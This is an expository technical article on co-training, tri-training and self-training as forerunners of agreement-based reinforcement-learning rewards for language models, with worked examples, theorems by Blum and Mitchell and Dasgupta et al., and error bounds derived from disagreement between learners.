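# Co-training and tri-training as precursors of peer-agreement rewards for language models

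## Pseudo-labels, views and rewards without correct answers

Co-training and tri-training are machine learning methods in which separate learners label examples for each other. Blum and Mitchell introduced co-training in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998), and tri-training followed in 2005. Both are forms of semi-supervised learning, where a program learns from a few examples with correct answers and many without. Since 2025, researchers have trained large language models in a similar way, without needing correct answers. They reward a model when its answer to a question matches another model's answer, or its own answer to a reworded version of the question.

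A labelled example comes with its correct answer, called its label. Labelling usually takes human effort. Blum and Mitchell's task, for example, was to recognise the home pages of university courses and staff. A person had to read each page to label it, while a crawler could fetch millions of unlabelled pages. Unlabelled examples can help only if their distribution is related to their labels. According to *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022), the usual assumption is that two examples in the same dense region of the data share a label.

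### Training on one's own labels

Self-training is the oldest and simplest way to use unlabelled data. A learner trains on the labelled examples, predicts labels for the unlabelled ones, and adds some of these predictions, called pseudo-labels, to the training set as if they were correct. It then retrains and repeats the process until no unlabelled examples remain or none qualifies to be added. Amini and colleagues point out that if the learner added all its predictions at once, the retrained version would perform just like the old one. The standard rule therefore adds only predictions above a confidence threshold.

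That threshold is hard to set because a high one adds few examples, mostly ones the learner already handles well, while a low one adds wrong labels. Kesgin and Amasyali (2024), in *Investigating Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Text Datasets*, tried self-training on four text-classification tasks with a threshold of 0.90. On news articles with 95% of the labels hidden, self-training reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for training on the labelled 5% alone and 95.1% for training with every label. Across the four tasks, they found no reliable gain from self-training.

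A more serious problem is that wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves. The learner fits a wrong label, becomes more confident in the mistake, and so is more likely to repeat it in the next round. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias. They trained an image classifier on its own predictions, starting from 4,000 labelled images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on the training set was high, but the classifier got 11.4% of held-out images wrong. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network's predictions less confident, cut the error to 7.2%. With only 500 labelled images, the error was 32.1% even with blending. They therefore also put a minimum number of truly labelled images into every training batch to counteract the pseudo-labels,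 a remedy that requires some true labels.

### Views and conditional independence

In co-training, each learner trains on pseudo-labels made by the other. This helps only if the two learners use different information. Blum and Mitchell therefore gave each learner its own view, one of several descriptions of the same example. For a web page, one view is the words on the page and another is the words in links pointing to it. Blum and Mitchell assumed that either view would be enough to classify the page correctly, given enough labelled data.

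Their other assumption is conditional independence: once the true label is known, one view tells nothing more about the other. Writing $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the views and $y$ for the label,

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid y) = P(x_1 \mid y)\,P(x_2 \mid y).$$

In this invented example, one spam detector uses the text of a message and another uses only the sender. The text detector flags 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and the sender detector flags 70% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. If the two views are independent given the label, then for each label the probability of any combination of outputs is the product of the detectors' individual probabilities. The last column shows a case where each detector catches as much spam as before, but the two tend to miss the same messages.

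| Text detector | Sender detector | Spam, independent | Legitimate, independent | Spam, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | flags | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| flags | passes | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| passes | flags | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| passes | passes | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

In the independent spam column, the text detector flags 0.56/0.70, or 80%, of the spam that the sender detector flags. It also flags 0.24/0.30, again 80%, of the spam that the sender detector passes. So if a message is known to be spam, the sender detector's verdict doesn't help predict the text detector's.

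The detectors' verdicts are still correlated when the labels are hidden. If half of all mail is spam, the text detector flags 64% of the messages that the sender detector flags and 29% of the rest. Under conditional independence, the verdicts are correlated only because both depend on the label, so agreement between them is evidence about the label.

In the dependent column, the detectors may also fail together because some spammers take over a colleague's account and write in ordinary office prose. The share of spam that both miss rises from 6% to 18%, although neither detector is less accurate on its own. Among the spam that the sender detector passes, the text detector now catches 40% instead of 80%. It therefore corrects far fewer of the sender detector's mistakes, and a shared "pass" is weaker evidence that a message is legitimate.

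Independence also affects which examples a learner trains on. If the sender and text views are independent, the messages that the sender detector flags as spam give the text learner a random sample of spam, with varied phrasings, plus some legitimate mail flagged by mistake. In self-training, the text learner would instead pick messages whose wording it already recognised. Blum and Mitchell note that at the other extreme, where the two views are always identical, unlabelled examples may give no useful information. They thought independence "somewhat plausible" for web pages, since a page and the links to it usually have different authors.

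### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model working on a mathematics problem produces a long text rather than a class label, and reinforcement learning is the usual way to train it on such problems. The model receives a question, called the prompt, and writes several responses, called rollouts, which differ because the model samples its words at random. A small program extracts the final answer from each rollout. In the ordinary, supervised version, the program compares that answer with the correct one and assigns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded rollouts more probable.

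Much of the work in this report uses one algorithm for that last step, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It grades each rollout against the others for the same prompt, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives this as the reason why GRPO often runs with many more samples per prompt than other methods do. For rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the advantage of rollout $k$ is

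$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Other terms in the objective keep each update small.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 7, and eight rollouts end in the answers 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 9, 15 and 20. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The two correct rollouts each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get −0.58. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

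### Rewards without the correct answer

Now take the correct answer away. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, replaced it with the most common answer among the model's own rollouts. If $a_k$ is the answer extracted from rollout $k$, the pseudo-label and the majority-vote reward are

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_b \sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{a_j = b\}, \qquad r_k = \mathbf{1}\{a_k = \hat{a}\},$$

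where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. In their experiments 64 rollouts voted on each question and 32 of those went into training. The rest is ordinary GRPO. It is self-training again, except that the pseudo-label decides a reward and the model makes new pseudo-labels throughout training.

The method worked better than the history of self-training would suggest. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on the questions of the AIME 2024 competition without the answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On another set of competition problems, an even smaller model scored more than 20 points higher after training than majority voting had scored before training. They had expected that earlier majority-vote score to be the upper limit.

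Part of their explanation is that a wrong pseudo-label can still produce right rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were the same as the true answer would have given. The model's wrong answers were so scattered (the most frequent answer made up 16.6% of the total) that most of them also differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly earned a 0. The effect is real, but the 92% makes the method look better than it is. Whenever the majority is wrong, every rollout that earns a 1 is wrong, and any correct rollout earns a 0. In the worked case above, the majority answer is 12. The three rollouts that say 12 get an advantage of +1.29, and the two correct ones get −0.77, the same as the other wrong answers, 9, 15 and 20.

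The direction of this push can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, considers one question with two possible answers, where the model gives the first with probability $p$ and three rollouts vote. The average update to the model's preference for the first answer is proportional to

$$p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive if $p$ is above one half and negative if it is below, so training moves the model towards whichever answer already leads, whether or not it is correct. For three rollouts, switching to GRPO's advantages changes only how fast this happens. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for a family of rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. These rewards make the model more confident in the answers it already favoured, which helps when its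 confidence tracks correctness and hurts otherwise. Analysing a single question cannot explain how a model ends up more accurate than its initial majority vote. That improvement presumably comes from what questions have in common, since training on one changes the answers to others.

Taking more rollouts does not fix the majority vote when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways the vote can fail. The sample may be unlucky, so that its winner is not the model's most probable answer, or the most probable answer may itself be wrong. With two possible answers and $m$ rollouts, each correct with probability $\rho$, the chance of an unlucky sample is at most $\exp(-2m(\rho - \tfrac12)^2)$. For a question with $\rho = 0.7$ and 65 rollouts, this bound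 is about 0.5%. For a question with $\rho = 0.3$, the same bound means the vote is wrong at least 99% of the time, and extra rollouts make the wrong result more certain. Wang and colleagues argue that one generally cannot tell these two questions apart without outside information, because both produce a decisive majority.

A peer-agreement reward looks for that outside information in another model. In the version of Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, who cite Blum and Mitchell as a forerunner, model A earns its reward by matching the majority answer of model B, and B by matching A's:

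$$r^{A}_k = \mathbf{1}\{a^{A}_k = \hat{a}^{B}\}.$$

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, get a similar effect from a single model by taking the pseudo-label from its answers to a paraphrase of the question. Only the target has changed from the majority-vote reward, and how much this matters depends entirely on what the target turns out to be. Here are the same eight rollouts from model A, with 7 still the correct answer:

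| Source of the target | Target | Advantage of "12" | Advantage of "7" | Advantage of "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 7 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| A's own majority | 12 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| B's majority, B is right | 7 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| B's majority, same error as A | 12 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| B's majority, another error | 9 | −0.38 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

If B is right, A gets the same update as it would from the correct answer. If B makes the same mistake as A, A gets the same update as it would from self-training. If B makes a different mistake, A is pushed towards B's answer of 9, but if none of A's rollouts had given that answer, all the rewards would have been 0 and A would not have been updated. B's vote can improve on A's own only on questions where their majority answers differ, and only if B is right often enough on those questions.

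The two spam detectors were in this position, where the benefit depended on how often both missed the same message. Theorems about this exist for the classical methods. Blum and Mitchell proved that, under conditional independence and a condition on how learnable the task is, two learners can turn a weak starting rule into an accurate one using only unlabelled examples. The starting rule normally comes from a few labelled examples, and each learner needs its own view that is sufficient for the task. Two language models often read the same prompt, and the reward they exchange may involve no correct answer at any stage. Which of the theorems' conditions do language models meet, and can anything weaker replace the ones they fail?

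## Co-training: two learners that label examples for each other

The closest forerunner of co-training was a method for telling apart the meanings of a word. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky (1995) trained a classifier to decide whether "plant" meant a living thing or a factory in each of 7,538 passages. He gave starting labels only to passages that also contained "life" (82) or "manufacturing" (106). The classifier trained on those, labelled the passages it was most confident about, and retrained with the new labels. Because a word nearly always keeps one meaning within a document, the method could also extend confident labels to other uses of the word in the same document, or use them to overrule doubtful labels. Across twelve words, with starting labels taken from dictionary definitions, it reached 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for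 a classifier that learned from hand-labelled passages but ignored the rest of the document.

The Yarowsky algorithm is self-training with a safeguard: a passage loses its label if the classifier's confidence in that label later drops. Abney (2004) points out in *Understanding the Yarowsky Algorithm* that the algorithm doesn't assume two independent views. Blum and Mitchell nevertheless saw two views in it, the document that a word occurs in and the words around it, and their own method makes the two views explicit.

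### Two views and one label

Since either view is enough to classify a page, Blum and Mitchell's model has a correct rule $f_1$ for the page text $x_1$ and a correct rule $f_2$ for the link text $x_2$. The two rules never disagree on an example that can occur:

$$\Pr[f_1(x_1) \neq f_2(x_2)] = 0.$$

They call any pair of rules that meets this condition compatible with the distribution of examples.

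Unlabelled examples can help because checking compatibility takes no labels. Suppose a learner is considering 1,000 possible rules for each view, which makes a million pairs. If the two rules in a pair disagree on even one unlabelled page, that pair can't be the correct one. The learner can discard it and use the labelled pages to choose among the pairs that remain. How many remain depends on the distribution of pages. Identical views don't help, because a rule paired with itself never disagrees and so is never discarded.

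The same idea can be drawn as a bipartite graph, with a dot on the left for each possible page text, a dot on the right for each possible link text, and a line between two dots if some page combines them. Suppose pages A and B have different texts, but the links to both read "course home". They share a dot on the right, so $f_2$ must give them the same label. Page C has the same text as B, but the links to it read "CS 302". B and C share a dot on the left, so $f_1$ must give them the same label. A and C therefore have the same label, although they have neither text nor links in common. In general, all examples in a connected part of the graph share a label, so one labelled example is enough to label the rest.

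Blum and Mitchell worked out how many labels this saves for a learner that only memorises. Take 1,000 equally common page texts and 1,000 equally common link texts, half of each belonging to course pages, and let any course text occur with any course link and any other text with any other link. A learner that sees only the page texts needs about 3,000 labelled pages before the chance of meeting an unfamiliar text drops to 5%. A learner that knows the whole graph sees two connected parts, each holding half the pages. If the parts have probabilities $P_j$, the chance that $m$ randomly chosen labels leave a new page undecided is

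$$\sum_j P_j (1-P_j)^m = \left(\tfrac12\right)^m,$$

which is 3% after five labels. The learner doesn't need to see all 500,000 possible pairs to find the two parts, either. The number of unlabelled pages it needs grows as $N \log N$, where $N$ is the number of texts in each view, or roughly 7,000 pages here if one ignores a constant factor.

Real page texts almost never repeat word for word, so a graph of exact matches would have hardly any connections. The learners have to generalise from one text to similar ones, and they make mistakes when they do.

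### The algorithm and its test

Blum and Mitchell tried this on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. The task was to pick out the home pages of courses, which made up 22% of the total. Both learners were naive Bayes classifiers, which estimate how common each word is in each class and then multiply those probabilities together as if words occurred independently. The procedure went as follows:

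1. Start with a set $L$ of 12 labelled pages (3 course pages and 9 others) and a set $U$ of unlabelled pages.
2. Move 75 random pages from $U$ into a small pool.
3. Train the page learner on $L$, using only the page texts.
4. Train the link learner on $L$, using only the link texts.
5. Let the page learner label four pages from the pool: the one it is most confident is a course page, and the three it is most confident are not.
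6. Let the link learner do the same.
7. Add these pages to $L$ with their pseudo-labels.
8. Refill the pool with eight random pages from $U$ and go back to step 3, for 30 rounds in all.

By the end, $L$ can hold 252 pages, and a person labeled only the original 12. The one-to-three ratio in step 5 roughly matches the ratio of course pages to other pages in the data. The algorithm uses a pool because the learners did worse when they could choose from all of $U$. Blum and Mitchell presume that a small pool forces the learners to pick more representative pages.

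The algorithm never removes a pseudo-label from $L$, so a mistake in the second round stays there for the remaining 28, whereas Yarowsky's classifier could withdraw a pseudo-label. The page learner and the link learner both train on $L$, so each learns from its own pseudo-labels as well as the other's, which makes the algorithm partly self-training.

Blum and Mitchell ran the procedure on five random splits of the data, each time keeping 263 pages aside for testing. They also tested a combined classifier that multiplies the two learners' probabilities. The average error rates were:

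| Classifier | Trained on the 12 labelled pages | After co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%. The combined classifier improves from about 29 wrong pages out of 263 to about 13.

The page learner halved its error, while the link learner hardly improved. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words to express a good approximation of the correct rule. If so, links alone aren't sufficient to classify pages, and one of the model's two main assumptions fails in the example that inspired it. The link learner's error rate stayed above 10%, but its labels still seem to have helped the page learner.

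The evidence is thin, though. It covers one collection of pages and one category, and Blum and Mitchell asked for more experiments. They compared co-training only with learning from the 12 labelled pages, not with self-training on the same pages, so one can't tell how much of the gain came from exchanging labels and how much from having more pseudo-labels. The results were also sensitive to the ratio in step 5, which they set from the known share of course pages. Someone with only 12 labels would have had to estimate that share.

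### How a weak rule becomes a noisy teacher

The theoretical part of the paper explains how a poor teacher can produce a good student. It starts from what Blum and Mitchell call a weakly useful predictor, a rule that is noticeably better than always giving the same answer. Their example is the rule "if the page contains the word 'handouts', it is a course page". Write $h(x_1) = 1$ when the word appears and $f = 1$ when the page really is a course page. The rule is weakly useful if, for some $\varepsilon$ that isn't vanishingly small,

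$$\Pr[h = 1] \ge \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[f = 1 \mid h = 1] \ge \Pr[f = 1] + \varepsilon.$$

So the word has to appear on a fair number of pages, and course pages have to be more common among them than among pages in general. The rule may miss most course pages.

The theorem also relies on a standard definition of learning from noisy labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) defines random classification noise as noise that flips each label with the same probability $\eta$, below one half, regardless of the example. A set of rules is learnable with such noise if some efficient algorithm, given enough noisy examples, will very probably find a rule that nearly always predicts the true label.

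**Theorem 1.** If the rules for the second view are learnable with random classification noise, and the two views are conditionally independent given the label, then a weakly useful predictor on the first view and unlabelled examples are enough to learn the task to any desired accuracy.

The proof applies $h$ to the first view of every unlabelled example and uses the result as a label for the second view. The link learner then has a large training set in which an example is labelled "course" if its page contains "handouts" and "other" if it doesn't. Many of these labels are wrong. But under conditional independence, the links don't help predict which pages within a class contain "handouts", so the errors are random noise for the link learner, though they may be more common in one class than in the other.

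Let $p$ be the share of all pages that are course pages, $c$ the share on which "handouts" appears, and $q$ the share of those that are course pages. The rule misses a course page with probability $\alpha$ and wrongly flags another page with probability $\beta$, where

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{qc}{p}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-q)c}{1-p}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1 - \frac{c(q-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

A weakly useful predictor has $c \ge \varepsilon$ and $q - p \ge \varepsilon$. Because $p(1-p)$ is also at most $1/4$, the two rates add up to at most $1 - 4\varepsilon^2$.

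For a worked case, take 1,000 pages with $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$:

| | "handouts" appears, label "course" | No "handouts", label "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages | 160 | 340 | 500 |
| Other pages | 40 | 460 | 500 |

Here $\alpha = 340/500 = 0.68$ and $\beta = 40/500 = 0.08$, which add up to 0.76. More than two thirds of the course pages have the wrong label, but the link learner can still recover the correct rule. Because the link view is sufficient, pages with the same link text are either all course pages or all other pages. About 32% of them will have the label "course" if they are course pages, and about 8% if they are not. With enough pages for each link text, the learner can tell the two cases apart.

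This can fail without independence. Suppose "handouts" appears mostly on the pages of laboratory courses, and the links to those pages tend to contain the word "lab". Pages with "lab" in the links to them might then be labelled "course" 80% of the time, while other course pages would get that label no more often than non-course pages. The link learner would learn to recognise laboratory courses, and more unlabelled pages would only reinforce this.

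### Why only the sum of the error rates matters

One of the two rates can exceed one half, as 0.68 does here, provided their sum is below 1. The condition $\alpha + \beta < 1$ is the same as $1 - \alpha > \beta$, which means that a course page is more likely than another page to get the label "course". If the sum is exactly 1, both kinds of page get that label equally often, so the labels carry no information. If the sum is above 1, course pages get the label less often than other pages. The labels are then still informative, but the learner will learn the opposite of the correct rule.

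That last case happens whenever $q < p$, that is, when the starting word is less common on course pages than elsewhere. The error could not be detected from the noisy data alone. As Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) explain in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, without the condition on the sum, swapping the two classes would explain the same data equally well. The unlabelled examples can make a rule much more accurate, but the starting rule has to determine which class is which.

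Blum and Mitchell call this lopsided classification noise. Earlier results had required each rate to be below one half, which would have excluded the "handouts" rule. According to Diochnos, the model with two separate rates appeared in Blum and Mitchell's analysis of co-training, and researchers now call it class-conditional noise.

Their first lemma reduces lopsided noise to the ordinary kind, by adding more noise. In the worked case, the learner takes the pages with the label "other" and changes 37.5% of those labels, chosen at random, to "course". The error rate among course pages falls from 0.68 to $0.68 \times 0.625 = 0.425$. Among other pages, it rises from 0.08 to $0.08 + 0.92 \times 0.375 = 0.425$. In general, if $\alpha$ is the larger rate, both end up at

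$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha - \beta},$$

which is below one half exactly when $\alpha + \beta < 1$.

Once the noise is even, a learner can look for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Diochnos explains why, using an argument that goes back to work by Angluin and Laird in the 1980s. A rule whose true error is $R$ disagrees with a share $\eta + (1-2\eta)R$ of the noisy labels, so a rule with fewer true errors also has fewer disagreements. But the gaps between rules become small. In the worked case, a perfect rule disagrees with 42.5% of the labels, and a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 44%.

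Telling such rules apart takes a lot of data. For a finite set $H$ of candidate rules that includes the correct one, the bound in Diochnos's survey is that

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta)^2} \ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to get an error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the learner knows the noise rate. With a million candidate rules, a target error of 10% and 95% confidence, that comes to about 156,000 examples, 44 times as many as the same formula gives with no noise. These examples need no labels from a person, but a weak starting rule is not free.

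A learner normally doesn't know $\alpha$ and $\beta$, since that would take labels. Blum and Mitchell's solution is to try every possible number of changed labels, train a rule each time, and compare the resulting rules on separate data with labels from the same weak predictor. The comparison needs care, because the raw number of disagreements can favour a useless rule. In the worked case, always answering "other" disagrees with only 200 of the 1,000 original labels, while the correct rule disagrees with 380. They therefore add up the disagreement rates within each label:

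$$\Pr[\text{rule gives "course"} \mid \text{label "other"}] + \Pr[\text{rule gives "other"} \mid \text{label "course"}].$$

By this measure, always answering "other" scores $0 + 1 = 1$, and the correct rule scores $340/800 + 40/200 = 0.625$. The correct rule now has the lower score, and this holds in general because the sum increases linearly with the same sum computed from the true labels. The ratio of positive to negative pages in the algorithm plays a similar balancing role, which is consistent with the results having been sensitive to that ratio.

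Both classes also have to be reasonably common. If every page were a course page and $\alpha$ were 0.7, 30% of pages would have the label "course". The labels would look the same if no page were a course page and $\beta$ were 0.3.

Once the link learner is accurate, it can label pages for the page learner, this time with very little noise. The proof therefore needs only one exchange, in which one learner labels everything, the other learns from those labels, and then labels examples for the first. The practical algorithm runs for 30 rounds, keeps only the most confident pseudo-labels and lets each learner train on its own choices, and Theorem 1 covers none of these features. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) describes the earlier theory as "only loosely related" to the co-training algorithms that worked in practice, and derives an error bound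 from how often the learners agree.

### When the two views sometimes conflict

On real pages, even the best rule for the links will sometimes contradict the best rule for the text. Blum and Mitchell's second theorem allows for this. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that $f_1$ and $f_2$ both give "course", $p_{00}$ the probability that both give "other", and $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the probabilities of the two kinds of conflict. Compatibility meant that $p_{10} = p_{01} = 0$. Theorem 2 requires only that the two rules be positively correlated, with $p_{11}p_{00}$ exceeding $p_{01}p_{10}$ by some margin.

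If a weak predictor has error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as a label for $f_1$, its rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ as a label for $f_2$ satisfy

$$1 - \alpha' - \beta' = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,\frac{p_{11}p_{00} - p_{01}p_{10}}{(p_{11}+p_{01})(p_{10}+p_{00})}.$$

The left-hand side measures how much usable information remains in the labels. For the "handouts" rule, it was 0.24 with compatible views. Suppose instead that $f_1$ and $f_2$ conflict on 20% of pages, split evenly between the two kinds of conflict, and that each gives "course" half the time. The fraction on the right is then $(0.16 - 0.01)/0.25 = 0.6$, and the remaining information is 0.144. If they conflict on 40% of pages, the remaining information is 0.048. The error rates then sum to 0.952, which is below 1, so the link learner can still learn $f_2$. By the bound above, it would need 25 times as many examples as with compatible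 views.

This is a surprisingly large relaxation, as Blum and Mitchell remark, but the theorem guarantees only that the second learner approaches $f_2$, the target rule for its own view. They deliberately leave open what the true label is when $f_1$ and $f_2$ conflict, so a learner could match $f_2$ perfectly and still be wrong on many of those pages. Blanchard and colleagues later extended the co-training result in another direction, to tasks where the input doesn't fully determine the label, so even the best possible rule makes some mistakes.

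Theorem 2 still requires conditional independence, now given the values of $f_1$ and $f_2$ for a page. Without it, the mistakes of the "handouts" rule could be correlated with particular kinds of link, as in the laboratory example, and the calculation would not apply.

### The authors' own doubt about independence

Blum and Mitchell call independence a somewhat plausible starting point for web pages, but immediately add that Theorem 1 could be taken to show that it is "perhaps not really so plausible after all". They explain why in a footnote, using the bipartite graph.

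Under conditional independence, any page text that occurs on course pages can occur with any link text that occurs on course pages. All the course pages therefore form one connected part of the graph, and all the other pages form a second. A compatible pair of rules has to give the same label throughout each part. With two parts and two labels, that leaves just four possibilities:

- the correct rules
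- their exact opposites
- "course" for every page
- "other" for every page.

If the independence assumption were true, someone with enough unlabelled pages and unlimited computing time could find the boundary between course pages and other pages without knowing what a course is. They would need the starting rule only to tell which side held the course pages. On this reading, Theorem 1 is mainly a result about computation, because it provides a way to find that boundary in a reasonable time.

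This fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Blum and Mitchell introduced compatibility to cover distributions that reveal something about the correct rule without giving it away. They offered it as an alternative to older statistical models in which, for example, each class forms its own bell-shaped cloud of points. In such a model, they pointed out, only two straight-line boundaries fit the unlabelled data, the best one and its opposite, so unlabelled data unsurprisingly help. Adding conditional independence brings their model close to the older ones, because unlabelled data then nearly determine the correct rule.

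Web pages are unlikely to satisfy the independence assumption. Among course pages, the one for a databases course is surely more likely than the others to have links that mention databases. A page and its links can also share a university, a lecturer or a year. Each of these shared traits splits the graph into clusters with few lines between them, so the learners can agree on a division other than the intended one. Two learners would rarely contradict each other if both separated database pages from everything else, or if both separated one university's pages from the rest. Agreement between the views is therefore not enough to identify the intended division. In the experiment, the learners had to rely on the 12 labelled pages for that.

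Co-training nevertheless cut the error on these pages by more than half, so it can help without exact independence. Blum and Mitchell left open how far one could relax the assumption and still prove that co-training helps.

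## When agreement between two learners bounds their error

Blum and Mitchell's theorem guarantees that two learners can become accurate, but gives no way to check how accurate a particular pair is. Measuring accuracy normally requires labelled examples. But under the right conditions, how often the two learners disagree on unlabelled examples puts an upper limit on their error rates.

### Two learners with independent errors

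Suppose two learners choose between two labels. The first is wrong with probability $e_1$ and the second with probability $e_2$, both below one half. Their errors are independent, and also symmetric, meaning that each learner is equally likely to be wrong whichever label is correct. The learners disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the disagreement rate is

$$d = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1).$$

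Subtracting $e_1$ gives

$$d - e_1 = e_2(1-2e_1) \ge 0,$$

because $e_1$ is below one half. The same holds with the learners swapped, so neither error rate can exceed $d$.

If both learners are wrong 20% of the time, they disagree on 32% of examples. Someone who knows only this disagreement rate can conclude that each learner is at least 68% accurate, which is a cautious estimate. The learners agree on the other 68% of examples, with both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so a shared answer is right 94% of the time. With ten labels, and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a shared answer would be right 99.3% of the time.

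Now suppose the two learners make exactly the same mistakes. They never disagree, so $d = 0$, but each is still wrong 20% of the time.

The bound can survive some dependence. If $e_{12}$ is the probability that both learners are wrong, then $d = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_{12}$, whether or not the errors are independent. It follows that $e_1 \le d$ exactly when $e_{12} \le e_2/2$. In other words, the first learner may repeat up to half of the second learner's errors. For two learners that are each wrong 20% of the time:

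| Share of errors in common | Both wrong | Disagreement | Is the error rate at most $d$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4% | 32% | yes |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | yes, with equality |
| 75% | 15% | 10% | no |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | no |

Without labels, one can't tell which row applies. A disagreement rate of 10% could come from two accurate learners or from two mediocre ones that make many of the same mistakes.

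The other assumptions matter too. If both learners are independently wrong 80% of the time, they again disagree on 32% of examples, but an answer they share is now right only 6% of the time. Two learners that always answer "not a course page" never disagree, although they would be wrong on 22% of Blum and Mitchell's pages. Their answers even satisfy conditional independence, because a constant is independent of everything else. The symmetry assumption in the derivation above excludes this case, but real learners are rarely symmetric, so a more general result has to exclude it in some other way.

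### A bound for many labels

Dasgupta and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't require symmetry and holds for any number of labels, $k$. It assumes that the two views are conditionally independent given the true label $y$. Rule $h_1$ uses only the first view, and rule $h_2$ uses only the second.

The idea behind it is the data-processing inequality from information theory. The mutual information $I$ between two quantities measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Here the two views are connected only through the label, so

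$$I(h_1; h_2) \le I(h_1; y).$$

If the rules' answers vary and usually match, they have high mutual information, and $h_1$ must carry at least that much information about the label. Two constant rules have zero mutual information, even if they always agree. Finding a pair with high mutual information requires no labels.

The rules may also abstain, and an abstaining rule's error rate counts only the examples it labels. This corresponds to the usual practice of keeping only confident pseudo-labels. Suppose a rule that chooses between two labels answers on 1,000 of a million examples and is always right on those. If it had to guess on the rest, its expected error rate would be 49.95%, which is hard to distinguish from coin flipping in a sample of that size. Letting it abstain keeps the 1,000 correct labels from being mixed with guesses.

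To compute the bound for label $i$, take the $n_i$ unlabelled examples on which $h_2$ answers $i$ and $h_1$ gives some answer. Let $\hat D_i$ be the share of these on which $h_1$ gives a different answer. The agreement gap is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, or $1 - 2\hat D_i$. Dasgupta and colleagues reduce it to allow for sampling error:

$$\gamma_i = 1 - 2\hat D_i - 2\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i = \sqrt{\frac{(|h_1| + |h_2|)\ln 2 + \ln(2k/\delta)}{2 n_i}}.$$

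Here $|h|$ is the number of bits needed to write down a rule, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The lengths matter because a learner that can choose among many complicated rules is more likely to find two that agree by chance.

**Theorem.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every pair of rules with $\gamma_i > 0$ for all $k$ labels. Each answer $i$ corresponds to a different true class, and on the examples of that class that $h_1$ labels, it gives an answer other than $i$ at a rate of at most

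$$\frac{\hat D_i + \varepsilon_i}{\gamma_i}.$$

Leaving sampling error aside, the proof has four steps:

1. A positive gap means that when $h_2$ answers $i$, $h_1$ also answers $i$ more than half the time.
2. Under conditional independence, this share is a weighted average of how often $h_1$ answers $i$ in each true class. At least one class must therefore be above one half. No class can be above one half for two different answers, so the $k$ answers match up with the $k$ classes.
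3. Let $q$ be the share of the examples in question that belong to the class matched with $i$. In the other classes $h_1$ answers $i$ at most half the time, so $1 - D_i \le q + (1-q)/2$, which gives $q \ge 1 - 2D_i$.
4. Every error that $h_1$ makes on this class is also a disagreement with $h_2$ here, so $q$ times the error rate is at most $D_i$. Dividing by $q$ gives an error rate of at most $D_i/(1-2D_i)$.

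If the rules disagree 2% of the time, the error rate is at most 2.1%, and if they disagree 10% of the time, it is at most 12.5%. At 32% disagreement, as in the earlier example, and with both labels equally common, the bound is 89%, compared with 32% under the symmetry assumption. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for rules that agree on nearly everything they label.

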